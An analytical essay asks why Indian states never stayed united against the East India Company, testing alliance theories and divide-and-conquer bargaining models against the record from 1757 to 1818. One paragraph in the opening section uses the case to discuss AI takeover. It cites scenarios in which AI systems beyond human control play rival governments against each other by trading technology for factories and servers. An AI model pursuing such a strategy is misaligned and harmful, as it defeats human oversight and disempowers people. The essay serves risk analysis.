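# Why Indian States Did Not Unite Against the East India Company: Alliance Theory and Its Lessons for Coordination Against a Powerful AI

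## The Company, the Indian states and the question of why they did not unite

The English East India Company was a trading firm, chartered in London in 1600, that ended up ruling most of India. Between 1757 and 1818 it defeated or subordinated nearly every large Indian state. It expanded from ports at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay, using an army of mostly Indian soldiers led by a small number of European officers, and it usually had at least one Indian ruler fighting on its side. Indian rulers might have stopped it by acting together, but they never stayed united for long. Historians and economists have offered several explanations, many of which draw on alliance theory, the part of international relations that studies when states join forces.

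### The states and their strength

The Company's rivals were the successor states of the Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India in the seventeenth century and began to break up soon after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707. In *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2010) groups these states by who took charge. In Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad, provincial governors stayed formally loyal to the emperor while running their provinces as their own. Elsewhere military commanders took over, chiefly the Marathas in the west and, from 1761, the general Haidar Ali in Mysore. The commanders mostly held dry, poor land, so they sent armies to demand protection money from richer neighbours, who generally paid, intrigued or looked for an ally and seldom fought.

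The Marathas were a confederacy headed by the Peshwa, a hereditary chief minister at Poona. Chiefs such as Sindhia and Bhonsle kept their own armies and budgets, and paid tribute to the centre when they chose to.

Roy's figures for revenue and army size come from various contemporary sources, and all are rough. The troop numbers for Indian states mostly cover the men at one battle or in one campaign, whereas the Company's figure for 1808 covers its whole standing army, so the two are not directly comparable.

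| Power | Where it lay | About 1765 | About 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Company | Coastal ports; Bengal from 1765 | Revenue £3m; 3,000 men at Plassey (1757) | Revenue £8m; 153,000 men (1808) |
| Marathas | Western India, with tributary lands to the north and centre | Peshwa's revenue £4m; 70,000 men at Panipat (1761) | Peshwa's revenue £4m; 50,000 men at Assaye (1803), with larger reserves |
| Hyderabad | The Deccan plateau | No estimate (£2.8m in 1707–09) | No estimate (£1.5m in 1853) |
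| Mysore | The southern plateau | Revenue £0.8m (1770); 23,000 men (1767) | Revenue £2.8m (1792), then £0.4m for the reduced state of 1799 |
| Awadh | The Ganges plain, between Bengal and Delhi | No estimate | Revenue £0.8m; 61,000 men at full muster (1792) |
| Bengal | The Ganges delta, with Bihar and Orissa | Revenue £2.6m (1764); 50,000 men at Plassey (1757) | Under Company rule; revenue £5.8m (1795) |

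In 1765, then, the Company was one middling power among several, with less revenue than the Peshwa. By 1800 it had twice the Peshwa's. But Roy estimates that the Indian states together still collected between £14m and £21m in that year, which would make the Company richer than any one of them and poorer than all of them combined. (That total overstates what a coalition could have raised. It includes rulers such as the nawab of Awadh, whose treaties with the Company already restricted what he could do with an army.)

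### Turning points, 1757–1818

- **1757:** The Company defeats the nawab of Bengal at Plassey.
- **1761:** Afghan, Awadh and Rohilla forces defeat the Marathas at Panipat, north of Delhi.
- **1764:** The Company defeats Awadh and Mir Kasim, the ousted nawab of Bengal, at Buxar.
- **1765:** The Mughal emperor grants the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.
- **1779:** The Marathas defeat a Company army at Wadgaon, near Poona.
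- **1780:** Haidar Ali of Mysore goes to war with the Company in the south.
- **1784:** The British Parliament passes Pitt's India Act, which limits unprovoked wars by the Company.
- **1790–92:** The Company, Hyderabad and the Marathas together defeat Haidar Ali's son, Tipu Sultan.
- **1799:** Tipu Sultan dies in a second defeat, and the victors take most of Mysore.
- **1803–04:** The Company defeats Sindhia and Bhonsle and annexes Maratha land.
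- **1817–18:** The Company defeats the Marathas again and ends the Peshwa's rule.

### The puzzle

The Company fought every major Indian power except Hyderabad, as Roy notes, but it rarely had to fight more than one or two at a time. Indian states did combine against it at Buxar in 1764 and on a larger scale around 1780, but neither alliance held together. More often, they allied with the Company. The economists Oak and Swamy (2012) write in *Myopia or strategic behavior* that the Company's Indian rivals "not only did not ally against it, but often supported it militarily". Historians have usually attributed this to short-sightedness, but Oak and Swamy reject that explanation for the war of 1790.

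Isolation, naivety and inexperience with coalitions also fail to explain why Indian rulers seldom united against the Company. According to The Diplomat (2025), some Indian kingdoms kept diplomats at each other's courts before the Company began to post permanent envoys in 1764. Roy points out that the ancient Indian manuals of statecraft all sanction intrigue as a weapon of war. Indian rulers also formed coalitions against other dangerous neighbours. Awadh and the Rohillas joined an Afghan invader to stop the Marathas in 1761, and thirty years later the Marathas and Hyderabad joined the Company to weaken Mysore.

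People who study the risks of advanced AI ask about this case because they can imagine an AI bargaining with rival states as the Company did. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman described AI systems, already out of human control, that offer advanced technology to countries lagging behind in AI in exchange for factories and server farms. Each government would know that if it refused, another might accept. Shulman compared this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local allies did most of the fighting and later fell under Spanish rule, and the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, added the Company as a second example. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, had already argued from the conquistadors that a small force with a modest edge in technology and diplomacy can win by recruiting one local faction against another, while warning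 readers that the author was not a historian. India is arguably a better test of that idea. Cortés took the Aztec capital about two years after landing, whereas the Company needed sixty years against opponents who cast their own cannon, hired European officers and had time to see what happened to the Company's earlier partners. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, applied a similar worry to individuals, modelling workers who do not help the first people to lose their livelihoods to AI because their own turn seems far off. Other writers compare the Company with AI firms rather than AI systems. The historian William Dalrymple did so in an August 2026 essay reported by Common Dreams, but his concern is whether governments can still control corporations rather than why the Company's opponents did not unite.

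### Six terms

*Balancing* means joining others, or arming oneself, to stop a threatening power. Awadh joined others against the Marathas at Panipat. Tipu Sultan tried to balance alone by building up a cannon industry and drawing up regulations to widen Mysore's tax base.

*Bandwagoning* is siding with the threatening power, for safety or for a share of the gains. Indian rulers usually did this through a subsidiary alliance, a treaty under which they paid for Company troops and gave up an independent foreign policy. Awadh fought the Company in 1764 and afterwards lived under its protection. Roy calculates that the nawab's payments for that protection came to about 74 per cent of his revenue in the late 1780s and early 1790s.

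*Buck-passing* means staying out of a conflict, hoping that someone else will take on the burden of stopping the threat. A Maratha chief would be passing the buck if he stayed at home while Mysore fought the Company, expecting Haidar Ali to wear it down for him. This is risky because it depends on another party's strength, but it can succeed.

A *collective-action problem* is a case in which all would gain from a joint effort but each does better by leaving it to the others. Suppose four households share a drain that floods, and every £100 that one of them spends on repairs saves each of the four £50. If all four pay, each spends £100 and saves £200. But whatever the other three do, a household that pays is £50 worse off than if it had kept its money, so the drain may go on flooding even though every household understands the sums. Unlike a buck-passer, who expects a neighbour to do the job,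 a household in this position may hold back even when it fully expects that no one will.

*Relative gains* are what one party gains compared with its rivals. The ruler of Hyderabad might have turned down a joint victory over the Company that enriched him a little and Mysore a lot, because neighbouring Mysore could have used the extra money to fight him.

A *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because whoever made it would lose something by breaking it or would find it hard to break. A tenant's deposit, for example, makes the promise to leave the flat in good order more credible. In *Commitment and Conquest*, Oak and Swamy (2010) argue that the Company's promises to Indian rulers were credible, though imperfectly so, and that the Company could not have succeeded otherwise. The paper's first version (2009) argues that Indian rulers had better reason to trust the Company's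 promises than one another's. That would matter a good deal, because a coalition depends on its members' promises to one another.

### Why "failure" needs care

To say that the Indian states failed to unite is to judge them with hindsight. The Company had no plan of conquest for them to detect. Roy argues that it enlarged its army mostly out of immediate anxiety about its neighbours, and for at least thirty years after Plassey mainstream British politicians condemned territorial expansion as bad for a trading company. The Company also lost battles in the 1770s. The Dutch traveller J. S. Stavorinus thought that if the English ever lost their power in Bengal, the expense of their own military would probably be the cause. An Indian ruler could reasonably have expected the Company to overreach and then retreat.

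The word also implies that the Indian states were a group that ought to have stood together. The governors of Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad formally owed allegiance to the Mughal emperor, the Marathas had built their power by defying him, and no ruler of the time had cause to think of India as one nation facing a foreign threat. The armies were also mixed. Most of the Company's soldiers were Indian, and Tipu Sultan and Sindhia both employed Europeans.

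The Indian states also had older enemies, who were much closer to them than the Company was. A Maratha army of some 80,000 men marched on Bengal in 1742, when the Company there was still a trading business with a fort. Maratha forces later pressed Awadh, Rohilkhand and Delhi for tribute, and Mysore wanted the Malabar and Coromandel coasts. Roy calls the result a market for protection, in which rich but militarily weak states paid one strong power to keep off another, and the Company's entry in the 1760s simply gave them another protector to choose from. Some merchants took a similar view. The bankers of Benares feared the collapse of their own state more than they feared British rule, according to a later book by Roy, reviewed in Open Magazine.

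This makes the terms harder to apply than they look. When the nawab of Awadh relied on the Company, he was bandwagoning if the Company was the main threat to him and balancing if the Marathas were. The second description is probably fairer for the 1760s, but it becomes less plausible over the following decades. By 1803 the Company had absorbed Bengal, reduced Awadh to a dependency and broken up Mysore, and the Maratha chiefs who faced it that year could hardly have seen it as just another protector. They still did not all fight together, and poor foresight is a weak explanation for that.

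## What alliance theories predict when one power grows

Political scientists disagree about whether conquest gets easier or harder as the conqueror grows. Each victory makes the next one harder if threatened states ally against the conqueror, but easier if they stay neutral or join the winning side. Scholars developed these theories mostly with European wars and the Cold War in mind, but each theory also implies what an Indian ruler should have done about the Company and how he should have justified it.

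### Balancing against power

Kenneth Waltz put forward the simplest theory in 1979. According to *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009), Waltz assumed that states are the main actors, with no authority above them, and that their first aim is to survive. He concluded that states tend to join the weaker of two coalitions, because the stronger one threatens them. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) quotes and disputes his claim that secondary states "flock to the weaker side" if they are free to choose.

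The assumptions suit eighteenth-century India fairly well. The Mughal emperor could still confer titles but could not make the successor states obey, and those states had good reason to worry about survival. The Marathas fit less clearly, because it is uncertain whether to count their confederacy as one state or several. Waltz's theory predicts that as the Company's revenue overtook the Peshwa's, the other states would ally against it, and any that found no allies would arm. Their old quarrels would matter little, because the theory holds that a state's strength makes it dangerous whatever its intentions.

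A single ruler who sided with the Company would not refute this. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, point out that Waltz wanted to explain patterns across a whole system of states, such as the way balances keep forming, and not the foreign policy of one government. Waltz also accepted that states often behave foolishly, and Mearsheimer concludes that the theory is better as a guide to how states should act than as an account of how they have acted. But India is a problem for the theory even at the level of the whole system. The Company grew for sixty years without provoking a lasting coalition against it, and by the end it ruled most of the country. A defender of Waltz could say that the Indian rulers were foolish and suffered for it, but would then have to give up the prediction that balances will form.

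### Balancing against threat

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt (1987) agreed that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning, but argued that states balance against threats, not power alone. In his account, how threatening a state is depends on its total resources, its proximity, its capacity to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. A ruler may therefore fear a rich, distant power less than a poorer neighbour that recently invaded.

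Hyderabad was in roughly that position in 1790. Its ruler, the Nizam, had the Company to his east and Tipu Sultan's Mysore to his south. The revenue figures are Roy's.

| Walt's factor | The Company | Mysore |
|---|---|---|
| Total resources | Much the richer: Bengal alone yielded £5.8m in 1795 | Revenue of £2.8m in 1792 |
| Proximity | Held coastal districts next to Hyderabad, but its richest province was far away | Shared a long border |
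| Capacity to attack | Good infantry and siege guns, but slow and expensive to move; had lost to the Marathas in 1779 | Fast cavalry and its own cannon; had taken Adoni, a Hyderabad fortress, in 1786 |
| Perceived intentions | Parliament had restricted unprovoked wars in 1784, but the Company had pressed the Nizam into giving up the district of Guntur in 1788 | Had been at war with Hyderabad and the Marathas until 1787 |

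The Company clearly had more resources. Mysore was arguably ahead on the other three factors in Walt's theory, though Guntur makes the comparison of intentions closer than it first appears, and it is hard to know how much weight the Nizam's court gave to an Act of the British Parliament. If Mysore was the greater threat, then Hyderabad was balancing when it joined the Company that year, as Walt's theory predicts. Waltz's theory predicts that Hyderabad would have joined Mysore, so Walt's theory fits this case better.

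Walt's theory does better partly because it is more flexible. Walt does not specify how much each of the four factors counts, so a historian who already knows which side the Nizam took can choose weights that produce the right answer. One way to guard against this is to keep the same weights for later years. After 1799 Mysore was no longer a serious danger to anyone, while the Company was richer, closer and more obviously aggressive than before. Weights that made Mysore the main threat in 1790 would therefore make the Company the main threat by 1803, or at least leave the Marathas as the only other candidate. Under the theory, the Maratha chiefs, at least, should certainly have combined against the Company.

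Walt allowed for exceptions. In Schweller's summary, balancing is most likely when a state is strong, has credible allies, and the outcome of the war is still open. If any of these conditions is missing, bandwagoning becomes somewhat more likely. Awadh met none of them after its defeat at Buxar, so Walt would expect it to submit to the Company. The conditions may also have weakened as the Company advanced. Each ruler who submitted left the next with one fewer potential ally, so the last rulers to face the choice had less reason to resist than the first, even though the Company had become more dangerous.

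Walt also argues that foreign aid and political penetration do little by themselves to cause an alliance. The Company's money and its envoys at Indian courts should therefore have won it few allies except among rulers who shared an enemy with it. Steven David, a critic of Walt whose work Schweller discusses, argues that insecure rulers often appease a foreign power so that they can deal with more dangerous opponents at home. Bengal in 1757 looks like an example. Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's own commanders, conspired with the Company before Plassey to remove the nawab, and took the throne afterwards. Schweller replies on Walt's behalf that such rulers are still balancing against the most dangerous threat. That may be so, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any ruler had some rival at home whom he could have feared more than the Company.

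### Bandwagoning for profit

Schweller objects that Walt counted only states that already faced a serious threat. We can learn little from these cases about why states form alliances when they are not threatened, and they leave out the many states that join a strong power to gain something.

Schweller describes a state's interests by comparing *x*, what it will sacrifice to gain more, with *y*, what it will sacrifice to keep what it has. The state is broadly satisfied if *x* is less than *y* and wants change if *x* is greater. "Jackals" will sacrifice a lot to defend their possessions and even more to extend them, but they prefer to follow a stronger aggressor and share the spoils. "Lambs" will sacrifice little for either purpose. They often give in to a threat, or keep their distance from the aggressor's current victim and hope that the aggressor tires, quarrels with its partners or changes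 its government before their turn comes.

European rulers bought followers in this way. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some territory, and paid subsidies to several German princes who had once opposed him. Napoleon enlarged Bavaria and Baden at the expense of smaller German states. Schweller argues that the coalition that finally beat Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutrals. If so, a conqueror who keeps rewarding his partners may never face a grand coalition. Schweller chose these cases to illustrate an argument, so statistical tests are needed to measure how often states follow a stronger power for reward rather than balance against it.

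An Indian ruler acting as one of Schweller's jackals would have haggled over territory before a war, joined when the Company looked likely to win, and lost interest once he had his share. He might also have wanted the land to help him defend himself if the Company later turned on him. Schweller quotes the historian Roy Douglas on Stalin, whose gains from the pact with Hitler also made the Soviet Union better able to resist Germany later.

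The dispute is partly about definitions. Waltz defined bandwagoning as joining the stronger coalition, Walt as aligning with the source of danger, and Schweller as joining the side that seems likely to win, whether for gain or for safety. When Hyderabad joined the Company and the Marathas against Mysore in 1790, it was bandwagoning by Waltz's definition, because that coalition was much stronger than Mysore. It was balancing by Walt's definition if the Nizam feared Tipu most, and jackal bandwagoning by Schweller's if he mainly wanted Tipu's land. A list of who fought on which side cannot settle the dispute, because the last two classifications depend on the Nizam's motives.

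### Leaving the fight to someone else

Waltz noticed that balancing can go wrong in two opposite ways when there are several great powers. Allies may commit to each other so firmly that one drags the rest into war, as in 1914, or each may wait for another to stop the aggressor, as in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder objected that this leaves a government unable to tell which mistake to expect, and they proposed that the answer depends on whether leaders believe attackers or defenders have the advantage. If leaders expect quick conquests, they must rescue an ally at once, because it may fall before they decide. If they expect long wars of attrition, they can wait, because the ally may hold out alone and even a victorious aggressor will be weaker by the end.

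Leaders' expectations about war affect their alliances even when those expectations are wrong. European leaders before 1914 remembered short wars and expected another, while their successors in the 1930s remembered the trenches and expected stalemate. Both groups were almost exactly wrong, according to Christensen and Snyder. They also reject the idea that ideological distrust kept France and the Soviet Union apart in the 1930s, since republican France had earlier allied closely with the Tsar. Religion is a doubtful explanation for the Indian states' failure to unite for a similar reason, since the Hindu Peshwa and the Muslim Nizam fought on the same side in 1790. However, two wars among much the same European powers are limited evidence for a general rule.

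The rule's prediction for India changes over time. The war of 1780–84 between Mysore and the Company ended with each side handing back its conquests, so in 1790 other rulers could reasonably have expected Tipu to hold out alone. The war of 1799 suggested the opposite, because his capital fell within about three months. The rule predicts that the Maratha chiefs would then have rushed to help one another. Not all of them did so in 1803, which counts against this explanation unless they still expected their own armies to hold out much longer than Tipu's had.

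In his 2001 work on great-power politics, Mearsheimer adds that a state bordering the aggressor finds it harder to stand aside than one with a buffer in between. A sensible buck-passer also stays on good terms with the aggressor and keeps its distance from the state it hopes will do the fighting, to avoid being drawn into the war. Friendly letters from an Indian court to the Company are therefore weak evidence of bandwagoning, since a buck-passer would have written them too. But buck-passing explains neutrality at most, so it cannot explain why Hyderabad and the Marathas sent armies to help the Company in 1790.

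Free-riding, the cause of collective-action problems like the flooded drain, is a more general idea that economists developed separately. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups will provide too little of a shared benefit unless contributors also get something for themselves. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied the argument to NATO in 1966 and concluded that the larger allies would carry more than their share. Suppose the first extra pound spent on joint defence is worth £1.50 to a large ally and 40p to a small one. Only the large ally pays. Each further pound is worth less as defence improves, and the large ally stops paying when the next pound is worth only £1 to it. If the small ally's benefit has fallen in proportion, that pound is worth about 27p to it. The next pound would therefore bring the two allies about £1.27 of benefit in total, but neither will spend it, and the small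 ally has contributed nothing.

In an alliance against the Company, the Marathas should thus have supplied most of the men and money while smaller partners contributed little. However, free-riding is probably not the main reason that such alliances were rare. Walt observes that work on collective goods mostly explains how existing allies divide the burden, rather than why they became allies. India also had only about half a dozen large states. In a group that small, one of them may be a pivotal party, whose choice decides whether joint resistance succeeds, and a ruler who knows that he is pivotal cannot expect the others to succeed without him. The benefit of resistance was also not shared equally. The Company could reward one ruler with land and punish another with invasion, so each had reasons for his choice that had little to do with the common good.

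### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco made the case for the importance of relative gains in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), against writers who thought that international institutions could overcome most obstacles to cooperation. Grieco holds that states try above all to prevent others from gaining on them, and writes the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it minds falling behind that partner. Grieco expects k to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an old ally.

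Suppose that a joint victory over the Company would bring Hyderabad 2 and Mysore 4. If the Nizam's k towards Mysore is 1.5, the victory is worth 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −1 to him, and he declines. Suppose also that a war alongside the Company would bring Hyderabad the same 2 and the Company 6. If his k towards the Company is 0.25, that war is worth 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 to him, and he joins. He chooses the partner who gains more only because his k towards the Company is lower, so an account of India based on relative gains has to explain why a ruler would mind Mysore's gains so much more than the Company's.

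Robert Powell used a formal model to suggest a reason. A partner's gains matter when he could use them to attack without losing much, and matter much less when he would lose more by fighting than he would win. On this view, gains by a hostile neighbour with fast cavalry are more worrying than gains by a trading company whose directors disliked paying for wars. This also brings Grieco's argument close to Walt's, since nearness and the capacity to attack are two of Walt's four factors.

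In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal defended an earlier result that relative gains matter less as the number of states rises. When there are only two states, anything one gains on the other is the other's loss, but among five, a state that refuses a good deal with one neighbour may fall behind the remaining three. India had enough large powers for this to weaken Grieco's argument, though less so if a ruler watched one rival far more closely than the rest.

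Schweller mentions in a footnote some evidence against Grieco's view that states care about relative gains. When the members of the League of Cambrai set out to divide Venice's territories in 1508, the biggest powers were to take the biggest shares. States worried about gaps between them should have resisted this. A similar test for India is whether rulers insisted on equal shares of any conquest, even where their partners were doing most of the fighting, as they should have if they cared about relative gains.

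### Divided states

Schweller later studied underbalancing, his term for when states recognise a danger poorly or respond to it feebly. The summary of his article *Unanswered Threats* (2004) calls such responses "paltry and imprudent" and predicts them mostly in fragmented states whose leaders have to worry about politics at home. According to E-International Relations' review, his book of the same name gives four causes: leaders disagree about whether there is a threat, persistent quarrels split the leadership, society is divided, or the government is too weak to ask much of its subjects. Schweller tests them on Britain and France between the world wars, France from 1877 to 1913, and the South American war of 1864–70, in which Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay fought Paraguay.

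This explanation seems promising for the Marathas. Because the chiefs had their own armies, a decision by the Peshwa to resist the Company would have committed very few of the soldiers needed to do it. The explanation also predicts that Mysore, where Haidar Ali and then Tipu controlled the army directly, would resist more consistently, and it did. But a historian can find quarrels at almost any court that made a bad decision, so a fairer test is to compare the same state at different times. If the explanation is right, the Marathas resisted well when their leaders agreed and badly when they did not. The evidence of disagreement should come from before each decision.

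### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations lead to the same behaviour. Schweller asks whether Stalin was bandwagoning to divert an attack or passing the buck to Britain and France when he signed the 1939 pact with Hitler, and doubts that there is any difference. But if a Maratha chief made a truce with the Company while Mysore fought on, his reaction when Mysore began to lose would depend on his motive. A buck-passer should have become alarmed, because he was relying on Mysore's survival. A ruler worried about relative gains might have been pleased, at least for a while, and a lamb would have tried to avoid attention.

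What would have changed a ruler's mind depended on his motive. An equal share of the gains might have won over a ruler who feared falling behind Mysore, and a larger share might have won over one who wanted land. A buck-passer would have needed proof that Mysore could not cope alone. None of these would have helped with a ruler who expected his allies to make a separate peace as soon as it suited them. As Oak and Swamy argue, the problem for such a ruler was that he could not rely on his allies' promises.

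The other main rival explanation to these theories is that Indian rulers were uncertain about the Company's aims, and the best evidence for or against it is the timing of their resistance. Walt made a similar point about the democracies of the 1930s, which did little while Hitler's aims were ambiguous and responded vigorously after March 1939. If uncertainty held Indian rulers back, we would expect them to have resisted in earnest after some comparable moment when the Company's aims became clear.

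Letters can help settle these questions, but rulers do not always give their real reasons. When Baden allied with Napoleon, the treaty's preamble said that renewed war threatened the independence of the German Empire. The historian R. B. Mowat, whom Schweller cites, thought its Elector had joined because France had already brought him a good deal of territory. A ruler's private instructions to his envoys are therefore better evidence than what he told the Company, and reasons he gave before a war are better evidence than those he gave afterward.

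| Explanation | Behaviour expected | Reasons rulers should give in their letters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing against power (Waltz) | States combine against the Company as it becomes the strongest, whatever their old quarrels | The Company has grown too strong for any one state | The strongest power goes on gaining allies for decades |
| Balancing against threat (Walt) | States oppose their most dangerous neighbour, and turn on the Company once nearer enemies are beaten | Recent invasions, raids and border disputes | Strong rulers with allies to hand call the Company the main danger and still help it |
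| Bandwagoning from weakness (Walt) | Weak or isolated states submit, mostly once a war is nearly decided | Resistance is hopeless and nobody will help | Strong states with willing allies submit early |
| Bandwagoning for profit (Schweller) | States under no great threat join the likely winner | Land, money and the return of lost districts | A ruler joins without bargaining over the spoils, or turns down a richer offer from the likely winner |
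| Underbalancing (Schweller) | Divided states respond late or feebly; cohesive ones respond well | Ministers disagree about the danger, or fear rivals at home more | A united court does nothing, or a divided one acts promptly |
| Buck-passing (Christensen and Snyder; Mearsheimer) | States stay neutral while another fights, and step in if it starts to collapse | Mysore can hold out, and both sides will wear themselves down | A ruler fights for the Company, or stays neutral while the state he relied on collapses |
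| Relative gains (Grieco) | States refuse to join a close rival, or insist on equal shares | Victory would make the rival too strong | A ruler accepts a deal that helps his closest rival more than himself |
| Free-riding (Olson; Olson and Zeckhauser) | Allies agree on the aim but send too little, and the largest carries most of the burden | The cause is good, but others should send troops first | A ruler who knows that his help is decisive withholds it, or small allies pay more than their share |
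| Uncertainty about the Company's aims | Rulers tolerate the Company until some act reveals its aims, then resist | The Company wants trade and revenue, and may soon withdraw | Rulers describe the Company as bent on conquest and still cooperate with it |
| Credible promises (Oak and Swamy) | Rulers prefer treaties with the Company to treaties with one another | The Company keeps its word better than the neighbours do | The Company breaks major promises and still finds willing partners |

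## Models of a strong actor dealing with weaker ones one at a time

Alliance theories mostly focus on how other states react to a dangerous one, but the Company also made offers to Indian rulers, usually one at a time. An actor that can do this may keep its opponents from uniting even if they all understand the danger. Economists and legal scholars have built formal models of this process, which they often call "divide and conquer".

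In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) use the phrase for several loosely related mechanisms, which they sort using two standard games. In a stag hunt, everyone does best by cooperating, but a player who doubts the others is safer acting alone. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can gain today by cheating, as a household does when it leaves its neighbours to mend a shared drain, and only the prospect of losing future cooperation deters it. A conqueror can exploit the doubt in the first game or the temptation to cheat in the second. In one recent model, the conqueror needs neither, because its victims cannot tell whom it intends to attack.

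### Separate offers

Suppose three states face the Company. Each will lose 10 if the Company dominates them, the Company will gain 12, and resistance works only if all three take part. A united front is therefore worth 30 to the states, while victory is worth only 12 to the Company. But the Company can win by paying just one state slightly more than 10 to stay out of the fight. That state ends up slightly ahead, the other two lose 10 each without compensation, and the Company keeps almost 2. Together, the three states are almost 20 worse off.

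Every state in this example is pivotal because resistance collapses if any one of them leaves, so the Company can break the front cheaply by winning over just one. If any single state could stop the Company alone, each would still be pivotal, but the Company would have to win over all three. That would cost more than 30 for a gain of 12, so it would not try. Knowing that a ruler was pivotal therefore tells us little unless we also know whether he could end the resistance by leaving or sustain it alone.

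The two abandoned states could try to outbid the Company, since they stand to lose 20 between them. Suppose each promises the wavering state 1.10 if the front holds. That state now has 12.20 to lose by defecting, which is more than the Company will pay, but the other two have only 8.90 each at stake, and the Company can buy one of them for 9. However the three divide their 30, at least one of them will have 10 or less to lose. A bond would work better. If each state first deposited 3 that it would forfeit by making a separate deal, the Company would have to pay more than 13 for a defection worth 12 to it. But someone has to hold the deposits and decide who has broken the agreement, and the successor states had no authority above them that could do this.

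The example adapts an old argument about monopoly. A monopolist sometimes asks its customers to promise not to buy from any rival. In 1956 Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued that such contracts cannot be profitable, because customers lose more from monopoly than the monopolist gains and would demand full compensation. By the same reasoning, the three states would be safe, because their loss of 30 exceeds the strong actor's gain of 12. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, answered that the monopolist does not need every customer to sign. If a rival needs 15 of 100 customers to produce efficiently, the monopolist only needs to sign up 86. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects no rival to appear, so he loses nothing by signing and may do it for free.

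In the general version of the problem, one actor makes separate contracts with several others, each of whom cares what the rest agree to. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, asked what happens if a rule forbids that actor to offer different parties different terms, or to steer them all towards the outcome it prefers. The two prohibitions reduce the amount of dealing if each party becomes more willing to deal as more of the others do, and otherwise have little or no effect. The three states fit the first case, because holding out is pointless once a neighbour has signed. If the Company had to offer all three the same terms, and they trusted one another, it would need more than 30 and the front would hold.

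The amount the Company must pay to break up an alliance also depends on how many states it takes to resist and on how the Company makes its offers. The table shows what it would have to pay for a victory worth 12. A state that signs loses its independence, worth 10, even if the others hold out.

| How the Company makes its offers | All three must resist | Any two can stop it | Any one can stop it |
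|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, to states that expect one another to hold out | Just over 10 | Over 20, so it gives up | Over 30, so it gives up |
| All at once, to states that expect one another to give in | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Over 30, so it gives up |
| One after another, in public | Almost nothing | Just over 10 | Over 30, so it gives up |

In the middle column, if the Company approaches the states in turn, it pays the first just over 10 and then needs one more signature. The second state knows that if it refuses, the Company will pay the third just over 10 to secure its gain of 12, because the money given to the first is already spent. The second state would then fall without compensation, so it signs for almost nothing. Only the first state can charge the full price, because if it refused, the Company would have to buy both of the others. When resistance requires all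 three states, even the first loses this power, because it knows that the Company can always buy the last.

Rasmusen and colleagues give a larger example, in a paper that Segal and Michael Whinston partly corrected in 2000. A monopolist needs 90 of its 100 customers to sign. Each customer is worth 10 to it in monopoly profit and would lose 14 by signing, so paying 90 of them to sign would cost 1,260 for a profit of 1,000. Suppose it has already signed 70 of them for 980. Signing 20 more would cost 280 and secure a profit of 300 from the 30 who remain. Those 30 can see that the monopolist would gain by paying for the last 20, so the next ten sign for nothing and so do the rest. The first 70 can reason the same way, so in principle the monopolist never has to pay anybody. A laboratory test, *Naked exclusion in the lab*, found that sequential offers did keep rivals out more often, but at a substantial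 cost that the theory does not predict.

The weaker parties could lose even if they trusted one another. Genicot and Ray, in *Contracts and Externalities*, rule out coordination failure and still find that the strong party succeeds, by making good offers to several agents at once and then approaching the rest one at a time on worse terms. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, works out the strong party's best order for a wide class of such games. The strong party ranks the agents roughly by how much each has at stake and starts with the one that has the least. It makes the first agent an offer worth taking whatever the others do, the second an offer worth taking once the first has accepted, and so on.

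Sequence helps the Company only if each state can see what the earlier ones accepted. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) shows that the strong party can use public offers to make refusal less attractive, which it cannot do in the same way with private ones. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) goes further and finds that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when offers are private and the agents have "passive" beliefs, meaning that a surprising offer does not change an agent's view of what the others have received. If any two states can stop the Company, it would then have to pay two of them in full when offers are secret, and it would give up. But secrecy does not protect the states when all three must resist, because the Company needs only one secret payment of just over 10. Passive beliefs are also a strong assumption, since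 a suspicious ruler who unexpectedly received generous terms would probably wonder what his neighbours had received.

The number of agents also matters. In the 1999 paper, if each agent's choice is slightly unpredictable, agents stop being pivotal as their number grows. One of half a dozen Indian rulers could bargain with the Company over his choice in a way that a single customer or voter among millions cannot.

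All these models assume that the strong party will pay what it promised, which is a large assumption when that party is a conqueror. Once the Company dominated the region, an allied ruler would have had no way to collect a debt from it, so he would have wanted money or land in advance, or some reason to think that the Company valued its reputation. If he saw only an even chance of receiving a promised 11, the promise would have been worth 5.5 to him, and the united front would have held.

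### A first attack that may be the last

*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models victims who, unlike the states in these examples, do not know exactly what the attacker wants. The attacker would gain b1 from conquering a first victim and b2 from conquering a second. Only the attacker knows these values, but everyone knows that b1 is at least as large as b2 and that each attack has a cost, c. When the attacker strikes the first victim, that victim surrenders or fights. If it fights, the second victim sees this and decides whether to join. If the second stays out, the attacker can attack it later.

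In the main example, the attacker beats a lone victim with probability p1 = .8 and two victims together with probability p2 = .2. The loss from conquest, l, is set to 1, and the loss from fighting, d, is .4. Each victim therefore expects to lose .2 + .4 = .6 by resisting jointly, 1 by surrendering, and .8 + .4 = 1.2 by fighting alone. A second victim that knew it was next would join, and the first, expecting help, would fight. Because the second victim decides after seeing the first one fight, neither has to guess whether the other will fight, and only doubt about the attacker's aims can prevent joint resistance.

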